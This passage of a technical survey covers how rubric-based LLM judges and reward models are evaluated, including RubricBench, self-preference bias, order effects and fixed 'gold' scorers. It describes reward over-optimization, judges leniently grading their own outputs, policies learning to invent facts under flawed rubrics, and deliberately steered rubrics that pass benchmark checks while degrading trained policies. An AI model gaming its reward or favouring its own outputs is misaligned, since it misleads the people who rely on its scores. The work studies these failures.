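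Rubrics add computation because a judge normally has to reread the whole rubric for every response. *RubriX* (Paramasivam and Rajkumar, 2026) avoids this with a model that compares vectors. Both authors work at CobuildX, which makes the model. The model never writes text, so it has no rule for when to reason.

The rubric describes several levels of quality for a criterion. A language model based on Qwen3-8B reads the conversation, the response and the criterion, and turns them into one vector. It turns the description of each level into another vector. The program then measures the cosine similarity between the response's vector and each level's vector, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. It multiplies the similarities by 100 and converts them into probabilities:

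P(level k) = e^(100 c_k) / Σ_j e^(100 c_j),

where c_k is the similarity to level k. For the egg question, the levels could be "gives no time", "gives one time" and "gives separate times for soft and hard yolks". If the similarities are 0.61, 0.62 and 0.64, the probabilities are about 4%, 11% and 84%.

RubriX has a numerical output like a discriminative reward model but can apply a new rubric without retraining. Its developers trained it on 34,261 examples covering 2,284 criteria. On 6,749 judgments with criteria that weren't in the training data, it chose exactly the right level 75.4% of the time. Jev, a commercial model that also outputs probabilities for a set of options, scored 57.1%, and Qwen3-8B, prompted as an answer-only judge, scored 49.8%. But the test rubrics came from the same sources as the training rubrics, which gave RubriX an advantage.

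Jev was more accurate than RubriX and the prompted Qwen3-8B on six of eight sets of judgments with human labels, and Qwen3-8B was the most accurate on the other two. RubriX was within about six points of Jev on most sets, but it was behind by 11.6 points on news summaries and 14.1 on pass-or-fail criteria for legal answers.

RubriX's advantage is speed with long rubrics. The level vectors don't depend on the response, so a program can compute them once and store them. After that, each judgment takes about 28 milliseconds, however long the rubric is. With five levels, the Qwen3-8B judge took 32 milliseconds when each description had 10 tokens, only about 4 milliseconds more than RubriX, and 516 milliseconds when each had 3,000.

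RubriX takes longer to score the first response with a new rubric, because it has to process the rubric once. This matters for systems like *DeepSeek-V3.2*, where every prompt has its own rubric. With five levels of 3,000 tokens, the first judgment takes about 423 milliseconds. Scoring 16 responses one after another would then take about 0.8 seconds, compared with 8.3 seconds for the Qwen3-8B judge. Paramasivam and Rajkumar switched off the feature that lets a server reuse computation when prompts begin with the same text. With that feature on and the rubric placed before the response, the gap would probably be smaller, because the judge would also process the rubric only once.

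## Rubric experiments checked against human labels

DeepSeek gives its judges a separate rubric for each prompt, but its reports don't measure how much the rubrics change the verdicts. Researchers can measure this by having the same judge score the same responses while they change only the rubric or how the judge applies it. They then compare the verdicts with human labels or with facts that a program can check.

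A wrong verdict can have two causes. In a rubric error, the rubric contains the wrong criteria. If the rubric for the South African question rewarded only brevity, a judge that followed it perfectly would choose "Jacob Zuma". In an application error, the rubric is right but the judge misapplies it, for example by accepting Zuma as the current president.

### Self-written and human-written rubrics

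For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected 1,147 preference pairs from existing datasets, looking for pairs that are easy to get wrong. In many of these pairs, the rejected response is at least 1.5 times as long as the preferred one, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.

Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each prompt, and a senior reviewer merged the two versions. Each rubric has 2 to 10 yes-or-no questions, usually 4 to 6. The annotators worked from the prompt alone, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to the winning response.

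Seven judges then compared the same pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the human rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Self-written | Human-written | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
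| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Self-written rubrics added less than 7 points for every judge except DeepSeek-V3.2. Human-written rubrics added another 22 to 28 points, almost as much for the strongest judges as for the weakest. Without a rubric, two judges did worse than guessing, because the benchmark over-represents pairs whose worse response looks better. Human-written rubrics would probably add less on ordinary pairs, where judges need less help.

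Three scalar reward models, which see no rubric, scored close to chance, with ArmoRM at 50.3%, InternLM2-Reward at 47.3% and Tulu-3 at 47.1%. *Support Vector Rubrics* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher score of 61.0% for a newer scalar model, the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2. GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric, so on these pairs neither kind of model has a clear advantage without a good rubric.

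Extra computation didn't close the gap between self-written and human rubrics. When RubricBench increased the number of rubrics each judge wrote per prompt from 4 to 32, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed at about 57%. Having the judges revise their rubrics changed accuracy by no more than a percentage point. With just two criteria drawn at random from the human rubric, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4%, higher than with 32 rubrics of its own, and with eight it scored 85.3%.

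### What self-written rubrics miss

Zhang and colleagues compared the human criteria with those from five methods of generating rubrics. The methods recovered 26% to 54% of the human criteria, and 54% to 76% of the criteria they produced matched no human one. An unmatched criterion isn't necessarily wrong, and the language model that did the matching agreed with human annotators on only 79% of a sample. Still, the human criteria they missed were often the decisive ones.

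One user asks what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year" and gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, but the generated rubric rewards a correct calculation, so a judge using the generated rubric prefers a response that assumes 3%. The same problem is more serious on safety prompts. A generated rubric tends to turn the request into a checklist, which rewards complying when the response should refuse. Judges scored 25 to 39% on the safety pairs with generated rubrics and 89 to 95% with human rubrics.

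A language model can also write the criteria. Sun and colleagues had one read preference pairs and propose criteria that separate the winner from the loser. A program then learned which criteria to use for which prompts and how to weight them. It used the Bradley–Terry loss, with the weighted sum of the judge's verdicts in place of the score gap. For pairs that the program still scored wrongly or as nearly tied, the language model wrote more criteria, along with new responses that were plausible but slightly worse than the winner.

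The system picks six criteria for each new prompt before it sees any response. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the system scored 82.8% on RubricBench, compared with 83.1% for human rubrics and 59.0% for self-written ones. It learned from about 36,600 preference examples and no human rubrics. This suggests that models can write good criteria when they have examples of what people prefer, and that the prompt alone doesn't give them enough information. Some of the gain may come from judging each criterion separately with learned weights. Human rubrics still did better on safety, at 92.5% against 83.8%, though that part of the benchmark has only about 80 pairs.

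Clearer criteria are not necessarily better ones. Without using any human labels, *Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026) looked for criteria on which five judges, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, disagreed, and had Opus 5.5 rewrite them. The judges scored 400 news summaries, 1,000 medical conversations from the HealthBench benchmark, and 360 dialogue responses, all of which had human labels. About a fifth of each dataset was reserved for finding the disputed criteria.

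On the summaries, the rewriting raised agreement between the judges by 0.069 (95% interval 0.046 to 0.092) on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Rewriting the same number of other criteria produced no such gain. The judges' correlation with expert ratings changed by −0.007 (−0.037 to 0.021). On the other two datasets, neither agreement between the judges nor correlation with the experts clearly improved. The judges applied the summary rubric more like one another but no more like the experts, so agreement among judges can't replace human labels in a test of a rubric.

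Another way to find missing criteria is to damage a response on purpose and see whether its score falls. Sharma, Kenstler and Liu's *RubricRobustness* did this to responses from HealthBench and WildBench by reversing the meaning of sentences, deleting sentences or adding irrelevant ones. Scores fell sharply as the share of reversed sentences grew, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant text lowered scores much less. It often had to affect more than 35% of the sentences before the score dropped by a quarter.

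*RubricAtlas* (2026) found a similar pattern in 30 long research reports. Deleting the passages that answered a question lowered the score for that question from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Adding 40% irrelevant text made no detectable difference, although the test was only large enough to rule out effects larger than about 3 points out of 100. If no criterion penalizes padding, a judge that ignores it is applying the rubric correctly, and the flaw is in the rubric. Training a policy with such a rubric would not encourage short answers.

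### How judges misapply a correct rubric

To compare the two causes of error, the RubricBench team had both people and Gemini judge 100 of the pairs, with human rubrics and with rubrics that Gemini had generated:

| | Human-written rubric | Generated rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Human evaluators | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Replacing the generated rubric with the human one added 31 points when people applied it and 29 when Gemini did. Replacing Gemini with a person added 9 points with the human rubric and 7 with the generated one. Errors in the rubric therefore did more harm than errors in applying it. With 100 pairs, the rubric effect is far too large to be chance, but the difference between people and Gemini is less certain.

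Some application errors occurred because judges ignored the rubric in their final choice. One judge noted that a response lacked the complete code the rubric required, but chose it for its better explanation. Another found that both responses failed a mandatory criterion and picked the one that met more of the other criteria. Newer judges make such mistakes too. In an example from *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026), a criterion required output in Chinese, but DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted English because the user had written in English.

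A more direct test is to reverse a criterion and see whether the verdict reverses. Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, did this on 1,000 HealthBench conversations with Qwen2.5-7B as the judge. The verdict changed in only 16.8% of cases with Gemma responses and 32.2% with Llama responses. They also kept the criterion fixed and compared a response written to meet it with one written to violate it. The judge gave opposite verdicts, as it should, in 37.7% of 493 pairs.

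These rates probably exaggerate the problem. A response that never mentions aspirin fails both "recommends aspirin" and "advises against aspirin", so the judge should give the same verdict on both. Mistral-7B, a small model, wrote the reversed criteria and the paired responses, and the researchers checked them only informally. The judge is also small and old, so the result is weak evidence about current large judges.

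### Judges that grade their own responses

A judge may apply a rubric more leniently to its own responses. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) measures this self-preference using how often a judge wrongly passes criteria that a response failed. It divides the rate for the judge's own responses by the rate for responses from unrelated models, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference. If a judge wrongly passes 12% of the criteria its own responses failed and 8% of those that unrelated models' responses failed, the ratio is 1.5.

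Twelve models served as both writers and judges. The team used two benchmarks where a program can establish the truth. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas". From LiveCodeBench, they used 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, and each judge had to predict whether a piece of code would pass each test. These are the ratios for some of the larger judges, with 95% intervals:

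| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 (0.48–2.53) | 20.15 (16.57–24.58) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.30 (0.81–1.85) | 5.97 (4.91–7.18) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 (0.64–1.32) | 1.78 (1.58–1.99) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 (1.02–1.14) | 1.03 (0.97–1.08) |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.30 (1.11–1.48) | 0.83 (0.62–1.07) |

Eleven of the twelve ratios on IFEval were above 1, but most of the intervals include 1. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is stronger. GPT-5 was right in 97% of its verdicts there, though, and when a judge rarely passes bad code by other models, even a modest error rate on its own code makes its ratio large.

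GPT-5's failures might also be subtler than those of weaker models. To check this, the team grouped the code by how hard it was for all twelve judges to assess. GPT-5's ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest, so difficulty explains only part of the effect. The rest may not be favouritism either, because a model that writes a bug after misunderstanding the problem is likely to misunderstand it again as a judge.

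The way the judge applied the rubric also made a difference. On IFEval, nine of the judges worked in four ways:

- **Single-criterion:** the judge marks one criterion per call.
- **All-criteria:** the judge marks every criterion in one call.
- **Direct assessment:** the judge reports only the fraction of criteria met, such as 2/3.
- **Pairwise:** the judge decides which of two responses meets the criteria better.

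Self-preference was clearly strongest in pairwise judging. It was about as strong when the judge marked each criterion separately as it was in direct assessment. It was slightly stronger when the judge saw one criterion at a time than when it saw them all. Splitting a judgement into small objective questions therefore doesn't remove the bias.

A majority vote of five judges from different model families helped only partly. Such a vote can't remove mistakes that most of the judges share. For GPT-5's code, it lowered the ratio from 20.15 to 4.18, but on IFEval the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance.

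Pombal and colleagues also examined HealthBench, where no program can check most of the criteria. Compared with how it scored other models, GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B gave itself almost 11. The reference was a majority vote of five language models, so these figures are weaker evidence than the results from IFEval and LiveCodeBench.

### The order of scores and criteria

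Many rubrics describe what each score from 1 to 5 means, and a judge may favour a score because of its place in the list. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) tested six open models on 2,816 items from four datasets. They listed the score descriptions in ten orders, so that every score appeared twice in every position. An unbiased judge would then pick each position 20% of the time.

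On news summaries, Gemma 3 27B picked the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B picked the first position more often, at 27.8% compared with 16.8% for the last, while GPT-OSS-120B picked the two almost equally often. Telling the judges to ignore the order had almost no effect. Adding worked examples of responses at both ends of the scale reduced the bias by about a third.

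On the two datasets with human ratings, Xu and colleagues compared the average score from ten different orders with the average from ten runs in the usual order. Varying the order detectably raised the correlation with human ratings in 8 of 12 combinations of judge and dataset, by up to 0.083, and never detectably lowered it. Random orders worked about as well as balanced ones, and three orders gave about two-thirds of the benefit for the judges that improved.

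The order of the criteria also matters when a judge scores several in one call. Order had a statistically significant effect in 58 of 60 tests, and moving a criterion changed its average score by as much as 0.80 on the five-point scale. This favors judging each criterion in a separate call, despite the extra cost and the slightly stronger self-preference. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) proposes a useful check that compares the verdict on a criterion judged alone with the verdict on it in a longer list.

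These shifts can change which response ranks first. When Xu's team varied the order of the score descriptions, the top-ranked of four responses changed on 15 to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Some of these changes may be broken ties, because ten runs in the same order give nearly identical whole-number scores, which can leave responses tied, while averaging over different orders can separate them. Even so, a user of best-of-n sampling would get a different answer.

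### Small models as rubric judges

Judging every criterion separately takes many calls, which makes small judges attractive. Xie and colleagues compared written verdicts, Yes/No probabilities and the hidden-vector probe on two sets of responses. The first has 4,168 responses to 1,042 general requests, with 25,008 labels in total. The second has 3,000 responses to 1,500 science questions, with about seven or eight criteria per question.

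The science questions were harder for the small judges. The table gives the results on 300 held-out questions for Qwen3 models without further training, on a measure where 1 is perfect:

| Model size | Written verdict | Yes/No probability | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.79 |
| 1.7B | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| 4B | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.85 |
| 8B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.86 |

Reading the probability instead of the written verdict made almost no difference for the two smallest models, but it added 0.24 at 4 billion parameters and 0.15 at 8 billion. Every method used the same criteria, so all these figures reflect errors in applying the criteria. They also depend on GPT-4o's labels. A human checked 600 decisions on the general requests and agreed with GPT-4o 90.9% of the time, weighted by the importance of the criteria. A small judge that matches GPT-4o more closely than the human did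 may be reproducing GPT-4o's mistakes.

When the 1.7-billion-parameter probe then served as the reward in reinforcement learning, the policy's rubric score on science questions rose from 0.232 to 0.643. With written verdicts from an 8-billion-parameter judge as the reward, the score rose only to 0.594, and judging took 10.7 times as long.

### Why old labels don't cover new responses

Experiments on fixed responses can't show whether one rubric trains a better policy than another, because the human labels cover only those responses and a policy in training keeps writing new ones. At the 512 responses per step used in *DeepSeek-R1*, 100 steps produce 51,200 responses without labels. Comparing two rubrics requires training two policies, which doubles that number.

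Accuracy on the old responses is a poor substitute because training changes how often each kind of mistake occurs. Suppose a rubric rewards precise figures, so its judge prefers responses that invent a missing interest rate. If only 1% of the labelled pairs involve missing information, this mistake lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point. But a policy trained with this rubric can learn to invent facts whenever a prompt leaves something out, and accuracy on the labelled pairs would not reveal this.

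Even without training, a rubric's accuracy on one dataset may not hold on another. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports rubric edits that preserved accuracy on a labelled benchmark but lowered it by up to 27.9% on the data developers meant to use the judge on.

Human-written rubrics like those in RubricBench can be used to score new responses, because the annotators wrote them from the prompt alone. But scoring each policy with the rubric used to train it would be circular, because the score can't show that the policy has become worse on a criterion the rubric lacks.

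A program can still label every new response correctly when the result is checkable, as with IFEval's instructions. For open-ended requests, researchers can pay people to compare samples from each policy, as Stiennon et al. and Ouyang et al. did, or have a frozen model score every policy's responses under the same instructions.

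## Using a fixed scorer to measure what a rubric changes

A frozen scalar reward model is well suited to measuring what a rubric changes because it takes no rubric as input, so its score for a given response stays the same when a researcher edits the judge's instructions. Its fixed preferences are a drawback for a developer who wants to score responses by new criteria.

Researchers can use a fixed scorer in two ways. The first is to have a judge compare the same pairs of responses under an old and a new rubric, then count how often its verdicts under each rubric agree with the scorer. Because only the rubric changes, a change in agreement comes from the rubric or from randomness in the judge's sampling. The second is to train one policy on each set of verdicts and have the scorer rate both policies' responses to new prompts. If the training is otherwise identical, a difference in scores comes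 from the rubric or from chance in training.

A fixed scorer keeps the same text format, length limit and treatment of ties throughout the comparison, as well as the same weights. If a researcher upgrades the scorer halfway through, the scores from before and after the upgrade are no longer comparable.

A fixed scorer can still be wrong, so a difference in its scores doesn't necessarily mean one rubric is better. That depends on how accurate the scorer is and whether it makes the same mistakes as the judge.

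### Gao's gold reward model

The design goes back to Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They wanted to measure over-optimization precisely, which takes many measurements of small effects, and human labels for all of them would have cost too much. They therefore put a model in the place of people. The 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT became the "gold" model, and its scores counted as the truth. The experiment had four steps:

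1. The gold model scored pairs of responses, and the higher-scoring response in each pair became the labelled winner. This gave 100,000 comparisons.
2. The team trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels.
3. Each proxy selected responses by best-of-n sampling or trained a policy by reinforcement learning.
4. The gold model scored the resulting responses.

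Because the zero point of a scalar score is arbitrary, the team shifted each model's scores so that the starting policy averaged zero.

The gold score first rose and then fell as the proxy's influence grew. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the original one. For best-of-n, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

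where α sets the initial gain and β the rate at which errors eat into it. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). The KL divergence for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so n = 1,000 gives a d of about 2.4 and n = 60,000 gives about 3.2. The team chose the formula from results up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000 well. Larger proxies and more training comparisons both gave better gold scores.

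The design is still in use. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) uses a 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model as the gold model and trains proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on its preferences. Raychev and colleagues use a learned reference judge for the same purpose.

In all these experiments, the gold model also supplies the training labels, so its scores are correct by definition. The goal of a rubric experiment is usually to learn what people would prefer, which the scorer can only approximate.

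### What agreement with an imperfect scorer reveals

Suppose that one response in each pair is better. The judge picks it with probability p and the scorer with probability a, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a) = (1 − a) + (2a − 1)p.

If a new rubric changes the judge's accuracy by Δp, the term 1 − a stays the same, and

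change in agreement = (2a − 1)Δp.

With a = 0.8, the factor is 0.6. An 11-point fall in agreement then implies a fall in accuracy of 11/0.6, or about 18 points:

| Scorer's accuracy, a | Factor, 2a − 1 | Accuracy change behind an 11-point fall | Pairs needed, relative to perfect labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 12 points | 1.2 times |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 14 points | 1.6 times |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 18 points | 2.8 times |
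| 0.7 | 0.4 | 28 points | 6.3 times |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 55 points | 25 times |

The last column is 1/(2a − 1)². A weaker scorer shrinks the change in agreement but leaves the sampling noise about the same, so the researcher needs more pairs to detect the change. At a = 0.5, agreement carries no information about the judge.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives a more general version, where the factor is sensitivity plus specificity minus one. Sensitivity is the chance of marking a correct answer as correct, and specificity is the chance of marking a wrong answer as wrong. When both equal a, the factor is 2a − 1. The factor also applies to win rates. If a policy wins 40% of comparisons under a scorer with a = 0.8, its measured win rate is 10 points below even. The factor is 0.6, so the true win rate is 10/0.6 points below even, or about 33%.

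Researchers can estimate a by comparing the scorer with human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that this measures agreement with the annotators, who also make mistakes. It also states the independence assumption for a judge and a human labeller: once the correct answer is known, an error by one gives no information about whether the other is wrong.

A scorer's accuracy also varies with the material. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, a predecessor of Skywork-Reward-V2, as a Bradley–Terry model trained on 80,000 public preference pairs. *RM-Bench* (2024) found that it was right 95.7% of the time on safety, 69.5% on chat, 60.6% on maths and 54.5% on code. If the errors are independent, a five-point change in a judge's accuracy would change its agreement with this scorer by about 4.6 points on safety, 2 on chat and less than half a point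 on code. On the benchmark's hard cases, where the worse response looks more polished, the scorer was right only 46.6% of the time. Because that is below 50%, a judge that improved on those pairs would, under the same assumption, agree with the scorer slightly less.

### When the scorer and the judge share a bias

Length is the most familiar shared bias. Scalar models can pick it up from their preference data, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes, and generative judges often have it too. In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, four judges picked the longer summary in about 74% of the pairs they decided, although the winners were only 13 or 14 words longer on average. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer summary can cover more of the article.

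Here is an invented example with equal numbers of pairs in which the better response is longer and in which it is shorter. The new rubric praises detail, which pushes the judge toward longer responses:

| | Better response is longer | Better response is shorter | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer's accuracy | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Judge's accuracy, old rubric | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Judge's accuracy, new rubric | 90% | 50% | 70% |
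| Agreement, old rubric | 77% | 59% | 68% |
| Agreement, new rubric | 86% | 50% | 68% |

The judge has lost ten points of accuracy, but its agreement with the scorer hasn't changed. If the new rubric had raised the judge's accuracy to 95% on the first group, agreement would have risen by about two points while overall accuracy fell by 7.5 points. The formula fails because the judge now makes its mistakes on the pairs where the scorer is least accurate.

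Researchers can't assume whether a scorer favours concise or verbose answers. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), a Llama-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters picked the correct answer to a grade-school maths problem 75.2% of the time when that answer was concise and 67.7% when it was verbose. A reward model built on DeBERTa picked it 49.5% of the time when it was concise and 83.7% when it was verbose. If a rubric makes a policy terse, the first scorer might overrate the change and the second might underrate it.

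Shared knowledge causes a similar problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used language models to judge other models' answers. A judge marked a wrong answer as correct when it had chosen the same wrong answer. This inflated the scores of models less accurate than the judge, especially models from the same provider. A scorer with the same base model or training data as the rubric judge could overlook the judge's mistakes in the same way.

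The scorer's error rate may also differ between the two conditions. Fiedler had Mistral Large grade two models' answers to biology questions. Sensitivity plus specificity minus one was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but 0.09 for Gemma 3 12B's. Correcting both models' results with a single set of error rates could produce a confident estimate of the difference between them that has the wrong sign. Policies trained under different rubrics also write different kinds of responses, so a correction that suits one may not suit the other.

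Some conclusions hold even if the scorer is biased. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades a policy's responses every 20 training steps, once with the judge used for training and once with a stronger judge from another model family. A constant bias shifts all of a judge's scores by the same amount, so it can't make one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. A growing gap between the two is therefore better evidence than a difference at a single step. This argument fails if the bias changes during training. For example, if one judge overrates long responses and the responses get longer, that judge's error grows too.

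### Two rubrics, two policies and one scorer

*Rubrics as an Attack Surface* (Ding, Pang and colleagues, 2026), also listed at ICLR as *When Rubrics Backfire*, applied the method to rubrics. The paper uses the term "rubric-induced preference drift" for cases where a rubric edit preserves agreement with the labels on a benchmark but lowers agreement in another domain.

To see whether the drift reaches a trained model, they followed these steps:

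1. Qwen3-14B, the judge, labelled 20,000 existing pairs per domain under the original rubric and again under an edited one.
2. The team trained one policy on each set of labels with DPO, starting from the same model.
3. Each policy wrote four responses to each of 1,000 new prompts per domain.
4. A frozen scorer picked the best of the four.
5. The scorer compared the two policies' selected responses, which gave a win rate.
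6. DeepSeek-V3, a generative judge, compared the same selected responses as a check. Ties counted as half a win.

Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored helpfulness, and Beaver, a 7-billion-parameter cost model that gives lower scores to safer responses, scored harmlessness. The team repeated the training with two starting models for each task and with pairs from the benchmark, the other domain, or both. For harmlessness, it started from uncensored models so that earlier safety training would not hide the effect of the labels.

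The team found that deliberately steered rubrics can pass the benchmark check and still produce policies that lose most comparisons with those trained under the original rubric. DeepSeek-V3 and the scalar scorers agreed on the direction of the effect, so it is less likely to be a quirk of one scorer. However, DeepSeek-V3 also had other roles in the experiment, and the team acknowledges that the stages were not fully separate.

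The scorers also had two roles, since they chose the best of four responses and then compared the choices. As in any best-of-n sampling, the highest score tends to go to a response that the scorer overrates. Gao and colleagues give a formula for a simple case, in which the score is the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero:

expected gain in quality = gain in score × Var(quality) / [Var(quality) + Var(error)].

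If the two variances are equal, only half of the apparent gain is real. This inflation affects both policies, but it favours one if that policy more often produces what the scorer overrates.

Selecting the best of four responses also changes what the comparison measures. Suppose a rubric leads a policy to write a bad response 25% of the time. If the four responses are independent, all of them will be bad on only 0.4% of prompts, so a good scorer will nearly always have an acceptable response to select. Selection also favors policies with more varied responses. The best of four draws from a normal distribution is on average about 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. If two policies have the same average quality but standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, their best responses would therefore average about 1.03 and 1.54 above that shared mean. DeepSeek-V3 judged the responses that the scalar models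 had selected, so its verdicts can't correct for either effect.

### What ordinary refinement did

Developers usually edit a rubric to improve it. One of the team's comparison conditions, called "Overfit", comes closest to this, because it refined the rubric only for agreement with the benchmark labels. The next table shows how often Qwen3-14B agreed with the datasets' own labels before and after the refinement:

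| Benchmark | Other domain | Benchmark agreement | Agreement in other domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, real-world requests | 72.8% → 73.8% | 61.9% → 60.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Chatbot Arena, creative writing | 72.8% → 73.8% | 59.1% → 58.2% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | RMB | 68.6% → 72.2% | 82.6% → 85.0% |
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | PKU-SafeRLHF | 67.4% → 68.7% | 69.8% → 65.1% |

Agreement on the benchmark rose in all four settings, while agreement in the other domain fell in three. Each test had 1,000 pairs. If the refined rubric changed the verdict on 15% of them, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.2 points. The falls of 1.5 and 0.9 points and the benchmark gains of 1.0 and 1.3 points are close to that, so they are uncertain. The fall of 4.7 points is about four times the standard error, so it is probably real.

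The effect also depended on the judge. When the team gave the same refined rubrics to Gemma-3-27B, agreement in the other domain changed by no more than a point in any setting. With DeepSeek-V3, it fell by 2.0 to 3.8 points in three settings and rose by 8.1 points on RMB.

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the team selected the refined rubric and doesn't reconcile them. According to one passage, the search used no data or feedback from the other domain. According to another, the team chose every method's final rubric using validation data from both domains, under a shared criterion that made a fall in the other domain more likely. If the second account applies to this condition, the selection partly caused the falls, and they are weaker evidence about the effects of ordinary editing.

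The paper reports policy comparisons only for the original and the steered rubrics, so it never used the fixed scorers to measure the effect of ordinary refinement. Detecting those smaller changes would have required a larger test. With a = 0.8 and independent errors, a 1.5-point fall in accuracy lowers agreement by 0.9 points. If 15% of verdicts change, a test needs about 7,400 pairs for that drop in agreement to reach two standard errors, compared with about 2,700 pairs with perfect labels. A scalar model can score the extra pairs with little compute, but using one doesn't make the errors independent, as the calculation assumes they are.

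### When the fixed scorer is a generative judge

A generative judge can also serve as a fixed scorer if researchers freeze its instructions along with its weights. The main risk is that the same model may have written the rubrics under test.

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested which example responses help a model write good rubrics. GPT-4.1 wrote a rubric for each prompt, and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini applied it to give rewards while GRPO trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 policy. GPT-4.1 then compared the policy's responses with those of a stronger Qwen3 model, without a rubric and in random order. The team deliberately used the same model to write the rubrics and judge the final responses, so that disagreement between writer and judge couldn't obscure which examples helped.

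As an outside check, the team used HealthBench for medical questions and PRBench for finance, both of which have rubrics by experts. The medical results were:

| How GPT-4.1 wrote the rubric | Win rate by GPT-4.1 | HealthBench score |
|---|---|---|
| From the prompt alone | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| After comparing two good responses | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| After comparing two excellent responses | 26.5% | 0.316 |
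| After four such comparisons | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| After four comparisons, with more varied responses | 34.4% | 0.351 |

The two measures agree on the main trend, which supports the conclusion that better and more varied examples lead to better rubrics. They disagree on the first step, where the win rate rose slightly and the HealthBench score fell. The disagreement was clearer with a scalar reward model. When Zhang and colleagues added responses from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the reward model's training data, the policy's win rate, as judged by GPT-4.1, rose from 26.8% to 30.7%, which alone would have counted as an improvement. But its HealthBench score stayed at about 0.303. They suspect that the extra data taught superficial features that appeal to a language-model judge.

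The same experiments show why researchers should test a scorer on responses as good as the ones it will rate. The rubric scores matched GPT-4.1's preference on 66% to 70% of pairs from the weaker base model, but on only 40% to 49% of pairs from the stronger model, with ties counted as errors. The paper's theoretical analysis finds that scoring mistakes among the best responses are the most harmful, because training moves the policy toward those responses.

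The two ends are even closer together in Ma, Zhao and colleagues' *ActReview* (2026), which trains a model to find weaknesses in research papers and suggest revisions. GPT-5.4 helped to create the training data, wrote the rubrics, scored the responses during training and then judged the results:

| Reward during reinforcement learning | Weaknesses found, overall score | Suggestions, overall score |
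|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 59.4 | 62.8 |
| One rubric for the whole task | 60.7 | 61.0 |
| GPT-5.4's direct judgement, no rubric | 65.1 | 68.7 |
| A separate rubric for each example | 69.3 | 73.4 |

The separate rubrics may produce better reviews, or they may just convey GPT-5.4's preferences to the policy more precisely. The table fits both explanations, and the paper lists this coupling among its limitations.

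Ma and colleagues also checked the final model with other judges. On 200 examples, Claude and human annotators both preferred it to three other systems, as GPT-5.4 had. When judging the overall quality of the weaknesses found, Claude and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other 86% of the time, and each agreed with the humans about 81% of the time. We would expect this pattern if the two models share some errors. In another test, people rated the final model above the version without reinforcement learning, especially on whether its suggestions would solve the problem. They also found that it presented one possible revision as strictly necessary in 17% of cases, compared with 6% for GPT-5.1.

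These checks support the final system, but they don't compare the four rewards with each other. People didn't test whether the separate rubrics were better than a single rubric or GPT-5.4's direct judgement.

### Checking the scorer

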